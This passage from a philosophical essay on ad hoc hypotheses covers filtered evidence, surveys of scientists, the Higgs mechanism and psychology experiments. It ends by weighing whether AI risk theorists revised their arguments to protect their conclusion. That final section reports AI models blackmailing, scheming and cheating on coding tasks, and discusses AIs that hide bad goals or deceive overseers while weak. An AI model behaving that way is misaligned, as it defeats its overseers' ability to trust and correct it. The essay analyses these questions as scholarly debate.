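White and some other philosophers doubt that discovering such an influence must always lower a person's confidence. Katia Vavova takes a middle position in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018). She distinguishes having good independent reason to think you are mistaken from merely lacking independent reason to think you are reliable. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or reasoning in question. On her view, people should revise a belief when they have good independent reason to think it is mistaken, but they need not first prove independently that they are reliable. Nobody could do that for all their beliefs at once, because they would have to set aside everything they might use in the proof.

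Vavova's distinction seems to me the right way to limit the argument, and it puts the burden of proof on the critic. If the neighbour has checked Anna's last ten excuses with the council and found nine of them false, he has evidence of error that does not depend on what he thinks about Mill Street. If he can say only that she likes the company, he has identified an influence but still needs to show that it leads her into error.

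### True statements that mislead together

A partisan can also mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose Anna tells the neighbour that the council had planned roadworks on Mill Street for that month, that the diversion takes twenty minutes, and that a passenger saw a van full of traffic cones. The neighbour could check each statement and find it true, and each fact favours her hypothesis a little. But she leaves out that the council postponed the work and that the driver arrived late at the depot.

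Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, uses a coin to show why the selection of evidence matters. The coin comes up heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and says truthfully that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. Calculating the probability under three possible reporting rules supports his claim.

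| The speaker's rule | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Report tosses 4, 6 and 9, whatever they are | 89% |
| Name three heads at random, if there are at least three | 59% |
| Name every head | 6% |

If the speaker's rule is to report tosses 4, 6 and 9, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, making them 8 to 1. If the speaker names every head, the other seven tosses must have been tails, and the odds become 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. If the speaker always looks for three heads to name, the report is weak evidence, because even a coin that favours tails will land heads at least three times in about 70 per cent of cases.

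Here Anna's motive is relevant because it helps the neighbour guess her rule for what to mention. Someone who wants to clear the company is likely to mention what favours it and leave out the rest. Once the neighbour knows the rule, he no longer needs the motive, just as with her search through the bus records.

A listener can also learn from how much a partisan finds to say. A partisan has every reason to make his list of points long, so a short list is a bad sign for his case. In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky describes listening to the clever arguer. The chance that box B contains the diamond starts at one half and rises with each point, then drops sharply when the arguer says "therefore", because the listener now knows that the arguer has nothing more to add.

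The remedy for selection is to find out what the speaker left out. Courts try to do this by giving each side an advocate, so that someone has a motive to present every piece of evidence. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes two clever arguers as almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes, but less useful for problems with many sides. It also explains that a complaint about selection is an evasion when the person complaining already knows the case well, including the best arguments for their own side. They have no reason to suppose that an opponent is hiding further facts that support it, so they have to deal with the facts the opponent has mentioned.

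Selection can happen even if everyone is honest and reports every result. A reader's comment under *The Genetic Fallacy* imagines a scientist at a drug company who works hard to show that a new drug does not cause the side effect most likely to stop its approval. The study is sound, but the team has spent its effort on that side effect and little on dangers nobody had thought of. Checking the published argument would not reveal this. Knowing the motive may therefore help even when the argument is fully open to inspection, since it suggests which questions the researchers never asked.

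Yudkowsky's own advice is close to this. He adopts Hal Finney's phrase "genetic heuristic" for the correct use of a claim's origins. He thinks that when clear evidence is lacking, people should trust experts more than others and be wary of those with suspect motives who offer only their own authority, but that technical arguments come first when they exist. He also argues that we change our minds less often than we suppose, so when a source turns out to be untrustworthy, we should reconsider everything we learned from it, even if we think we have moved on, without assuming that the opposite is true.

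### Where this leaves the accounts of ad hocness

A logical account avoids the genetic fallacy because it doesn't use a hypothesis's origin to judge it. Historical accounts do appeal to origins, and whether they commit the fallacy depends on what connects the origin to the evidence. Giere connects the two by asking whether a test could have exposed a false model. Zahar's criterion comes closer to the fallacy, since it discounts a fact as evidence merely because the theorist was trying to explain it.

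A symptomatic account relies on a premise about how often people with a certain history or motive produce faulty hypotheses. This is legitimate if the premise is true, but a critic who has thoroughly inspected a hypothesis and still counts the motive against it commits the genetic fallacy.

A defender of the motivational account commits the fallacy if they claim that Anna's hypothesis deserves less belief than Ben's simply because she wanted to save a theory. They can avoid it by criticising her conduct, such as her leaving out the postponed roadworks, and making no claim about Mill Street. Alternatively, they can produce evidence that people with her motive propose such hypotheses when they are false. Her motive would then matter only as a sign of how she probably reasoned, which is already the symptomatic account.

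## How scientists and readers use the charge in practice

Philosophers usually test a definition of ad hocness on a few episodes from the history of science. Schindler also asked working scientists what they thought. Their answers can show whether a definition fits what scientists mean by the term, but not whether a hypothesis deserves less belief because of its author's motive, since most scientists could be wrong about that.

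### A survey of scientists and philosophers

Schindler recruited 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science through email lists, social media and heads of department. All had a PhD or were studying for one. Three of his questions were about prediction and ad hocness.

Schindler asked whether new phenomena that a theory correctly predicts are better evidence than known phenomena that it explains. The same share of natural scientists and philosophers, 54.7 per cent, said they are, compared with 36.4 per cent of social scientists. The margin of error for 214 people is about seven percentage points, so natural scientists as a whole may be evenly split. The answers also provide little evidence about historical accounts, because Schindler did not ask whether it matters which data the theorist used. He left this out partly because he doubted respondents would understand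 what it means to use evidence in constructing a theory.

He then asked respondents what they thought about using ad hoc hypotheses and how much they agreed with four statements describing such hypotheses.

| Percentage of each group | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use ad hoc hypotheses | 26.2 | 24.6 | 18.6 |
| Use them in certain circumstances | 54.2 | 62.9 | 61.6 |
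| They are nothing to worry about | 19.6 | 12.5 | 19.8 |
| Agree: no independent empirical support | 60.3 | 59.6 | 67.5 |
| Agree: many free parameters | 54.2 | 59.3 | 51.2 |
| Agree: not testable | 50.9 | 48.2 | 44.2 |
| Agree: doesn't cohere well with what we know | 43.5 | 40.0 | 39.5 |

A lack of independent support was the most popular feature in every group, though only narrowly among social scientists. Untestability divided people most, with 28 to 38 per cent of each group rejecting it. Incoherence, the feature closest to Schindler's definition, got the least agreement. However, he could reply that a hypothesis may fit well with what we know even if no theory gives a reason to believe it, and that a free parameter is itself a sign that the theory gives no such reason.

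None of this counts against a motivational account. Schindler introduced the four statements by telling respondents that ad hoc hypotheses "are introduced to save a theory from refutation", and asked what other features they could use to identify one. He took the motive as given and did not ask how much it mattered. He also asked how to recognise ad hoc hypotheses, not what is wrong with them. A feature can help identify an ad hoc hypothesis without being what is wrong with it, so someone who thinks the only fault is the wish to save a theory could agree with all four statements.

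Respondents who would use ad hoc hypotheses in certain circumstances could describe those circumstances, and 281 did. Of the 234 scientists among them, 53 said that such a hypothesis is acceptable when it helps to develop a new theory, 34 when it is testable, and 27 when there is no alternative. Twenty-five would accept one only temporarily, and 16 would accept one if its user admits that it is ad hoc. Schindler counted some answers under more than one heading. The conditions that the hypothesis be temporary and that its user admit it is ad hoc concern how someone uses it, so two scientists could use the same hypothesis and only one of them meet these conditions.

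The 34 scientists who require testability must think that some ad hoc hypotheses are testable, contrary to Popper's definition. Respondents who would never use ad hoc hypotheses were especially likely to agree strongly that they are untestable, while those who saw nothing to worry about tended to deny it. Schindler suggests that Popper may have influenced the stricter group. The two groups may also have had different hypotheses in mind, in which case they disagree more about what "ad hoc" means than about good practice.

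### The words scientists choose

Holton's survey of scientists' writings, which Votsis quotes, lists terms for the ad hoc hypotheses scientists accepted and, separately, for those they rejected. Sorting the terms by what they describe shows a pattern.

| What the term describes | Accepted hypotheses | Rejected hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| How believable it is | likely, plausible, reasonable, not inconceivable | unlikely, implausible, unreasonable, improbable |
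| How it strikes the scientist | elegant, appealing | ugly, bothersome |
| How it fits with the rest | natural, fundamental | artificial, contrived, complex, unnecessary |
| What it is for | auxiliary, working hypothesis, "assumed a priori to get the desired results" | |

Only four of these terms are plainly about taste, while eight are about whether the hypothesis is believable. The list for accepted hypotheses includes the phrase that comes closest to stating a motive, "assumed a priori to get the desired results". "Contrived" and "artificial" might refer to how someone made the hypothesis, but a reader can call a novel's plot contrived without knowing how the novelist worked.

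Holton's list of terms is weak evidence, because he did not say how often scientists used each one. Schindler also objects that Holton's only evidence that some ad hoc hypotheses are acceptable is that scientists sometimes described them favourably.

Some physicists applied the negative terms to the contraction hypothesis. In Schindler's account, Albert Michelson called it "rather artificial", although he had at first been keen to explain away his own result. Lorentz admitted that inventing a special hypothesis for each new result was "somewhat artificial". In 1889 FitzGerald offered the contraction as almost the only way to reconcile Michelson's experiment with Augustin Fresnel's theory of the ether, but by 1894 he was teaching that the experiment had proved it. Holton took such differences to mean that ad hocness depends on the context and on who is judging.

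### The Higgs mechanism

Physicists called the Higgs mechanism ad hoc in print for more than thirty years. The mechanism is part of the Standard Model, the theory of elementary particles and every force except gravity. The model's equations must have a property called gauge invariance, or the theory stops giving consistent predictions at high energies. Writing the particles' masses directly into the equations destroys this property. In 1967 Steven Weinberg avoided the problem by using the Higgs mechanism, which adds a field to the model. Particles get their mass by interacting with the field, and the equations remain gauge invariant.

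Friederich, Harlander and Karaca (2014), in *Philosophical perspectives on ad hoc hypotheses and the Higgs mechanism*, collected physicists' objections. The main ones were these:

- Nobody had detected the particle that the mechanism implies. Lee Smolin mentioned this when he found "a certain ad hoc quality" in the mechanism.
- The particle would be the only elementary one with no spin, a kind of built-in rotation that all the others have.
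- A similar process in superconductors arises from pairs of electrons, and physicists can derive it from known forces. In the Standard Model they just choose equations for the Higgs field that give the required result.
- The masses of quarks and of particles such as electrons have to come from experiment. Gian Giudice, a theorist at the CERN laboratory, counted 13 adjustable numbers and called this part of the theory "frightfully ad hoc".
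- The Higgs particle's own mass is the sum of two contributions. If the model holds up to the highest energies that physicists consider, these contributions must cancel to about 34 orders of magnitude, and nothing in the theory explains why they should.

The mechanism was never ad hoc by Popper's definition, because it predicted a new particle, but physicists kept calling it ad hoc while they were searching for the particle.

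No one introduced the mechanism to save a theory from a failed prediction, either. Physicists had known for decades that electrons have mass, and nobody had seriously proposed a version of the model in which they do not. Weinberg was solving a theoretical problem. Friederich and colleagues conclude that the mechanism does not strictly satisfy Leplin's definition, which requires a conflict with an experimental result, but they think it satisfies the spirit of it. The case counts against the strict motivational view that a hypothesis is ad hoc only if someone adopts it to protect a theory from contrary evidence. It also conflicts with the description of ad hoc hypotheses that Schindler gave his respondents.

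A defender of a motivational account could include the aim of saving a theory from a theoretical difficulty among the motives that make a hypothesis ad hoc, which would cover Weinberg. But the physicists hardly discussed Weinberg's aims. The closest remark is by Edward Farhi and Roman Jackiw, who wrote that physicists had introduced spinless fields "solely to effect the symmetry breakdown", the process that gives particles mass. They added that there was no other compelling theoretical reason for such fields. "Solely" therefore describes how little else the fields do in the theory, and the remark would be just as true if Weinberg had introduced them out of curiosity.

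The number of free parameters does not explain the physicists' verdicts either. Supersymmetry, the most studied alternative, adds more than 100 parameters to the Standard Model, yet many physicists hoped it would fix the problems with the Higgs mechanism.

In July 2012, two teams at CERN announced a particle with the properties expected of the Higgs boson. Friederich and colleagues argue that the Higgs mechanism was then no longer ad hoc, because it had independent support. They acknowledge that the discovery answered none of the other objections to the mechanism and think that it made them more pressing.

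Schindler replies that if most of the reasons for calling the mechanism ad hoc still stand, it is still ad hoc. The discovery showed that the particle exists, but earlier ad hoc hypotheses, such as Planck's, also turned out to be about real things. He adds that none of the physicists Friederich and colleagues quote on the aftermath says the mechanism stopped being ad hoc. These physicists discuss whether to keep worrying about the unexplained cancellation, and one of them, Christof Wetterich, had made his argument in 1984, before the discovery.

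Schindler has the stronger argument here. Among the physicists who called the mechanism ad hoc, Smolin complained about missing evidence, but Jackiw and Giudice complained about assumptions that nothing in the theory explains. Detecting the particle did not explain those assumptions. However, Schindler's evidence about what happened after 2012 is mostly an absence of quotations. A search of physics papers from before and after the discovery could show whether physicists now call the mechanism ad hoc less often, and what reasons they give when they do.

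### Whether the term is any use

Hunt (2012) concludes in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* that the term "ad hoc" is unhelpful. Schindler quotes him as saying that in the end there are "only hypotheses—full stop". Hunt argues that scientists apply the term according to their "individual aesthetic senses" rather than any established definition, and that it is meaningless because they can withdraw it once new data come in.

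The argument from new data is weak, because a hypothesis can gain a theoretical basis it once lacked, as Planck's proposal did. The argument from taste is stronger. Schindler thinks his survey refutes it, because most respondents regarded ad hoc hypotheses as less than ideal and agreed about some of their features. But people can agree that ugly buildings are undesirable and tend to be badly proportioned, yet disagree about which buildings are ugly. Schindler did not ask his respondents to judge actual hypotheses. To test Hunt's claim, he would have to ask many scientists to judge whether the same hypotheses were ad hoc and see how often they agreed.

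The Higgs case is better evidence against Hunt. Friederich and colleagues point out that the objections rested on working principles of particle physics, such as the principle that a theory should not depend on an extremely precise cancellation. When experiments at CERN found the Higgs particle but none of the new physics that this principle had led people to expect, some physicists began to doubt the principle. They were treating it as a claim about the world that evidence could count against. A preference that physicists justify by past results and reconsider in light of new ones is more than a personal taste, even if, as Hunt could answer, tastes also change to suit successful theories.

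Hunt may still be right that the term "ad hoc" is unhelpful. Giudice could have made his point by saying that the theory leaves 13 numbers unexplained. Schindler agrees with Friederich and colleagues about which objections the discovery answered, and they disagree only about whether to still call the mechanism ad hoc. If critics named the fault instead, they would lose little, and readers would know which fault they meant.

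### How readers respond to attacks on motive

Scott notes that people use the charge of ad hocness to discredit hypotheses in courtrooms as well as in science, often without using the term "ad hoc". In a courtroom, the charge's effect depends on an audience that may be unable to examine the hypothesis.

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), the psychologist Ralph Barnes, with Johnston and other colleagues, measured how such attacks affect readers. They ran the same experiment with 439 American college students and then with 199 adults from across the United States. Each person read 24 scientific claims on unfamiliar or invented topics, such as the claim that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Six of the claims came with an attack on the study or on the researcher. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale, and the psychologists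 compared the ratings of attacked claims with the average ratings of the same claims without an attack.

| Attack | Fall in rating, students | Fall in rating, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study has a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The researcher fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The researcher has a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
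| The researcher's university had low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Other researchers consider the researcher sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four attacks all lowered the ratings, with no significant differences between them. The last two had no significant effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected a flaw in the study to matter more than a conflict of interest.

These readers may not have been committing a fallacy, since they had only the researcher's word for each claim, and a financial interest is a reason to trust that word less. It is more surprising that learning of the interest lowered their opinion of the claims as much as learning of a fault in the evidence itself, such as the lack of a control group.

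A reputation for sloppiness hardly affected the ratings, even though careless researchers make mistakes too, so participants were not simply estimating how likely the researcher was to be wrong. Barnes and colleagues suggest that attacks on integrity are more effective than attacks on ability. The wording may also have contributed. In the foot-powder example, participants read as fact that the researcher had been a paid consultant for the manufacturer, but only that many of his colleagues felt he was sloppy.

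The experiments do not show whether readers would ignore a motive once they knew how good the study was, because no claim came with both a conflict of interest and either a flaw or an assurance that the study was sound. Only the attack about fabricated data in the same study criticized both the researcher and the evidence, and there the misconduct was itself the flaw. The motive was also financial, and readers may think differently about a scientist who is merely attached to a theory.

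Barnes and colleagues mention a study by Wolters and others in which scientists rated a researcher's methods as much more important to credibility than the source of funding. Scientists may be less swayed by motive than other people, but the scientists in this study were reporting what they considered important, whereas Barnes and colleagues measured what changed people's ratings. Schindler's survey has the same limitation, since scientists may judge hypotheses by standards other than the ones they report.

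Readers also often have their own opinions on a topic. Gierth and Bromme (2019), in *Attacking science on social media*, showed people Facebook posts containing scientific claims about homeopathy, genetically modified organisms, crime by refugees or childhood vaccination. Comments under the posts attacked the researchers' methods, expertise or motives, or said that the topic was too complex. How people judged the comments depended on what they already thought about the topic. Barnes and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics to avoid this influence, so their figures may not hold for public controversies. In a London School of Economics blog post, they asked for further studies with different materials and methods.

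### An experiment that would separate motive from content

To find out what people mean by calling a hypothesis ad hoc, an experimenter would have to vary motive and content independently. This could be done with four stories about the late bus, with each reader seeing only one. The speaker would be either Anna, who wants to clear the bus company, or Ben, who only wants to know when to leave home, and would blame the delay on either the roadworks in Mill Street or a hindrance that left no other trace. All four stories would state that the speaker had the same evidence, since readers might otherwise assume that Anna had less. Readers would then say whether the explanation is ad hoc, and the motive and content accounts predict different answers.

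| Account | Anna, roadworks | Ben, roadworks | Anna, traceless hindrance | Ben, traceless hindrance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivational | ad hoc | not ad hoc | ad hoc | not ad hoc |
| Logical, based on testability | not ad hoc | not ad hoc | ad hoc | ad hoc |
| Popper's 1974 definition | not ad hoc | not ad hoc | ad hoc | not ad hoc |

The participants should include scientists, because many other people do not know the term "ad hoc", and an everyday substitute such as "excuse" already implies a motive. Suppose participants rate how ad hoc the explanation is, and Anna's motive raises the rating by 0.4 standard deviations for the hindrance that leaves no trace but not at all for the roadworks. The experimenter would need about 784 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

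Readers should also rate how likely the explanation is to be true. On a symptomatic account, it is reasonable to trust Anna's explanation about the roadworks less than Ben's if people like her tend to adjust the details to suit themselves. Half of the readers could also see a report by an engineer who did not know who had proposed the explanation. The engineer would confirm that a diversion around Mill Street takes twenty minutes, but would not know whether the street was closed that day. If readers had distrusted Anna because she might have invented the twenty minutes, the report should narrow the gap in trust between her and Ben. If the gap stayed as wide, they would probably be counting her motive against the explanation itself.

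## The charge that AI risk theorists revise arguments to save their conclusions

Some researchers believe that AI systems far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe or even kill everyone. Critics sometimes complain that the arguments for this belief keep changing while the belief stays the same. The complaint could be about what the new arguments claim, how the researchers arrived at them, or why the researchers wanted them. The critics who make it in most detail discuss the first two at length but say little about motive.

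### Three versions of the charge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that building machines much smarter than people was likely to end in catastrophe. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identified two premises behind this conclusion. The first was that it is difficult to give a machine goals that match what people want (the alignment problem). The second was that superintelligence would probably arrive in a sudden jump. A jump would let one system overpower all its rivals and would leave people no chance to solve the alignment problem by trial and error.

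Later writers gave up one premise or both. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace kept the alignment problem but dropped the jump, arguing that human values could gradually lose their influence as misaligned AIs spread through the economy. Others pointed to dangers unrelated to alignment, such as misuse, war between great powers, and competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski noted that these arguments were generally less detailed than the early ones. He also wanted to know which arguments motivate people who work on AI risk, to help them assess the case and decide what to work on, but he did not accuse anyone of choosing arguments to save a conclusion.

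The conclusion also changed. Adamczewski thought that the dangers unrelated to alignment would rarely threaten humanity's existence, and that Christiano and Grace seemed to leave open whether the dangers they described would. Someone who gives up Bostrom's argument for one about misuse should therefore reach a milder conclusion. The charge would fit someone who switched arguments in this way but kept predicting extinction as confidently as before.

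It is unclear how many people revised their arguments. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo counted at least six arguments and pointed out that one can believe any of them without the others. In the discussion of that piece, he considered several explanations for the shift in arguments. He thought two of them would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, but he did not say the same of a third, that readers had misinterpreted the original arguments or that their proponents had only changed their emphasis. A field's arguments can also change because the field comes to include different people, without anyone revising their views. One reader of Adamczewski's essay suggested that people who worried about misuse in 2010 may never have changed their minds, and that the AI risk community came to include them.

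In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) criticized Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that alignment is very hard. Barnett thought that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in March 2023, should persuade them that alignment is easier than they had believed. On his account, they answered that GPT-4 did not bear on the part of the problem they had always considered hard. Barnett objected that this misdescribed their earlier position. He did not speculate about why, and he added that their present arguments matter far more than whatever they got wrong ten years earlier.

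Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Counting arguments and AI* quotes its thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied that this thesis rests on a theory that "only ever explains data after the fact". They left open whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret their past claims or had always made claims vague enough to fit anything, so their charge concerns both the theory's history and its content. One of their headings refers to the use of unfalsifiable theories "to mask their lack of evidence", which suggests a motive, but they give no evidence of one in the text below it.

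The argument continued into 2026. Vasco Grilo reposted *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum that January because he liked it. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a post on the website LessWrong, reproduced the text with comments on possible errors.

### Did the theorists expect machines to misunderstand?

Barnett's post concerns a change that anyone can check against dated texts. In the popular version, theorists used to warn that machines would fail to understand human values, and when language models turned out to understand them quite well, the theorists switched to saying that machines will understand human values but not care about them.

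The early texts include passages that seem to fit this story and others that contradict it.

| Date | Writer | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Yudkowsky, on a wish that goes wrong | "You failed to ask for what you really wanted." |
| 2013 | Bensinger, title of an essay | "The genie knows, but doesn't care" |
| 2014 | Bostrom | "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." |
| 2015 | Soares | "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor" |
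| 2016 | Soares | "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." |
| 2023 | Yudkowsky, after GPT-4 | Getting something into an AI's preferences "is different from getting it into the AI's predictive model" |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | An AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" |

The 2007 passage comes from a parable in which someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Many readers took this to mean that machines would lack common sense. But by 2014 Bostrom was answering the objection that a machine that clever would surely know what we meant. In *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, the answer begins "Yes, it knows" and then explains that the machine's goal is still the one its programmers wrote down. Yudkowsky likewise warned, in his contribution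 to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), that "raw cognitive power does not intrinsically prevent" a bad outcome.

The popular story is therefore wrong about what MIRI's writers and Bostrom said of superintelligent machines. Years before GPT-4 existed, they said that such machines would understand us. Barnett agrees that the story is wrong and calls it a straw man.

In his own version of the argument, Barnett separates two tasks. One is to specify human values, by which he means producing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. The other is to get an AI to pursue what the function rates highly. Specifying values takes more than understanding them, because an AI that understands our values might lie about them or keep silent. Barnett argued that MIRI had considered both tasks hard, and that GPT-4 had made specification look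 much easier, since anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer.

The texts from 2015 to 2017 give him considerable support. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Soares that was largely about how a machine could learn what to value. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

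MIRI's writers read the same texts differently. In the replies to *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. In his view, human wishes are complex, so putting the right ones into an AI's preferences takes a lot of information, however well the AI can predict them. Bensinger explained that the cauldron example illustrated how hard it is to define even a small task so that a machine can pursue it as forcefully as possible without serious side effects, and that it was never about a broom that fails to understand "fill".

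Soares added that he had always used "specification" to mean more than answering ethical questions as well as an ordinary person. The hard part was identifying concepts that would still be worth pursuing when a very powerful system pursued them. He pointed out that people can answer everyday dilemmas without being able to describe a good future in a form suitable for such a system. Barnett found this standard inconsistent with the 2007 parable, which concerned the judgements "you would make", not those of an ideal moral thinker.

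Each side is right about part of the record. MIRI's writers had long distinguished understanding from motivation, and in their 2017 agenda they warned that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them. But they also presented specification as a serious difficulty in its own right, and a reader in 2017 could easily have thought it was the main one. Bensinger granted in the replies that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to adopt the goal its designers chose.

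### An expectation about timing

The theorists do seem to have been wrong about the order of events. In 2010 a reader wrote to Yudkowsky that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." If machines learn language only just before they become superintelligent, nobody will have time to use that ability to make them safe. A critic who writes as gallabytes argued that this expectation had been a major part of MIRI's case and had proved wrong.

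Bensinger wrote that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and that this was "an update to some of our models". But he denied that their forecast about language had been a major part of the case. These positions are consistent, since someone can be surprised by how early a capability arrives and still think it is of little use for the task at hand.

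His side therefore asked how GPT-4 would help. One respondent compared consulting it to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. That procedure is also easy to specify, but it solves nothing. Others thought this a poor analogy because a stranger is slower than the machine and knows little about its plans, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and share all its information.

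Bostrom's book had already described a way to use such an ability. In a method that *Superintelligence 20* summarises, designers give a machine temporary values and replace them once its concepts are sophisticated enough for it to understand human values. The machine would need to reach this understanding while people can still change it. GPT-4 is evidence that this is possible, which should be good news even to someone who always expected the machine to understand us eventually.

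### How far the conclusion should have moved

Critics find it suspicious that MIRI's writers remained so pessimistic, but this proves little by itself. As an invented example, suppose a good outcome requires success at both specification and motivation. A theorist initially gives specification a 50 per cent chance of success, and motivation a 10 per cent chance if specification succeeds.

| | Specification succeeds | Motivation then succeeds | Good outcome |
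|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| After GPT-4 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| After GPT-4, conclusion protected | 90% | 5.6% | 5% |

After GPT-4 the theorist becomes far more hopeful about specification, but their estimate of the chance of disaster falls only from 95 to 91 per cent. Someone who had given motivation a 50 per cent chance of success would have lowered their estimate from 75 to 55 per cent. We should therefore expect only a small change in the conclusion from an honest theorist who always thought motivation was the main difficulty.

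The last row shows the revision that critics suspect, in which the theorist lowers the second figure just enough to keep the same conclusion. This figure then works like the free parameter k in y = kx, and the theorist has no reason for its new value except wanting a particular answer.

Yudkowsky did offer a reason for pessimism. He called the success of deep learning, the method behind language models, "a huge update against alignment success", because people cannot easily tell what goes on inside such systems. He counted the central role of language models as a small update in the other direction, since a machine that thinks partly in English might be easier to monitor. His reason for pessimism is independent of the anomaly, because researchers can study how well they understand a network without first deciding whether GPT-4 is friendly. One commenter objected that developers can read and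 change every number inside a network, and another replied that access to the numbers is different from understanding them.

The exchange contains no estimate of the second figure from before GPT-4, so a reader cannot tell from it whether that figure changed. Soares wrote that he had "long said" that most of the problem lies in pointing a powerful AI at anything at all, but the 2015 to 2017 texts that Barnett quotes contain no estimate of how much of the difficulty lies in each part. If theorists published separate estimates for each step of their arguments, critics could see which ones changed and ask why.

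### Is the later claim ad hoc?

Critics think AI risk theorists rescue their conclusion by claiming, roughly, that an AI may understand what people want, and usually do it, without having motives that would keep it safe once it became much more powerful.

On a historical account, it matters that theorists made this claim before any evidence threatened their conclusion. Bensinger's essay is from 2013, and a comment under it warned of flawed designs that "appear to operate well while the AI is in subhuman mode". Nobody used GPT-4's good behaviour to construct the claim, so that behaviour is use-novel. But it doesn't support the claim, because the claim allows for that behaviour without implying it.

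One participant in the discussion came closer to a real prediction. He recalled telling staff at an AI company in late 2021 or early 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. Another participant replied that GPT-3 came out in 2020, so he might have already adjusted his views to language models. His recollection is also weaker evidence than a dated text would be.

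A motivational account gives a similar answer, because a claim from 2013 can't have been invented to save a theory from GPT-4. Theorists could still have started to rely on the claim more heavily in order to save the theory. That would be a fact about their conduct, of the kind Scott's account of accepting a hypothesis too soon was meant to capture. No critic has produced evidence that theorists had this aim.

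On logical accounts, whether the claim is ad hoc depends on what it rules out. If it concerns only superintelligent machines, no observation today can refute it, and Barnett and colleagues would be right to call it "functionally unfalsifiable". But if progress is gradual, the claim also has consequences for earlier systems. A commentator on Adamczewski's essay explained that less capable systems with bad goals should sometimes fail to hide them, or get caught trying to deceive people.

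In the online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of AI behaviour, including blackmail and scheming by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and cheating on coding tasks by an earlier Claude model. They argue that these cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts and unlike what one would expect if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are human behaviours, so the list fits a theory of "human drives" better.

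This reply is in tension with the charge that the theory is untestable. If evidence can favour human drives over alien ones, the theory of alien drives must imply something that the evidence can count against. Barnett and colleagues could answer that Yudkowsky and Soares keep the theory too vague for anyone to hold them to it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that researchers would have had a 90 per cent chance of finding such behaviour by now if AIs had either alien or human drives, and a 30 per cent chance if niceness were easy to train (the easy view). Finding it makes each theory of drives three times as probable as before relative to the easy view, but doesn't favour either theory over the other. If researchers had found no such behaviour, alien drives would have become a seventh as probable as before relative to the easy view. If Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour in favour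 of their theory, they must also accept that its absence would have counted against it.

They come close to denying this when they write that a model's friendly talk is "just not very much evidence" about its internal state, since its makers trained it to talk that way. This is sensible as a point about talk. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say something similar about a coworker who brings cookies to the office, since a poisoner would bring them too. But we dismiss that suspicion because we already know a lot about coworkers. If friendly behaviour is equally likely on both views of AI, the dispute depends on how plausible each view was beforehand.

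Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most goals that would lead an AI to act friendly would have terrible results if a powerful AI pursued them. *Counting arguments and AI* objects that arguments of this form would also prove that a phone's autocorrect cannot work, since most of the words it could suggest are wrong. The number of bad goals matters only if training does not strongly favor the good ones.

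### A reason from the theory of training

Bensinger argued that training tends to correct an AI's false beliefs but not its bad goals. A reasoning error that makes an AI worse at chemistry will probably make it worse at economics too, so training for competence corrects beliefs in many areas at once. But caring less about people doesn't make an AI worse at chemistry, so this training doesn't correct its goals in the same way.

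A reader writing as 1a3orn replied that developers decide what training penalises. If half the training examples reward decent behaviour, training penalises bad behaviour as much as false beliefs. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose real goal is to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that pleasing its makers will eventually help it do so, it behaves exactly as they wish, and training has nothing to correct. 1a3orn thought this ignored how training works, because a system's goals come from the behaviour that training reinforces, and developers control which behaviour that is.

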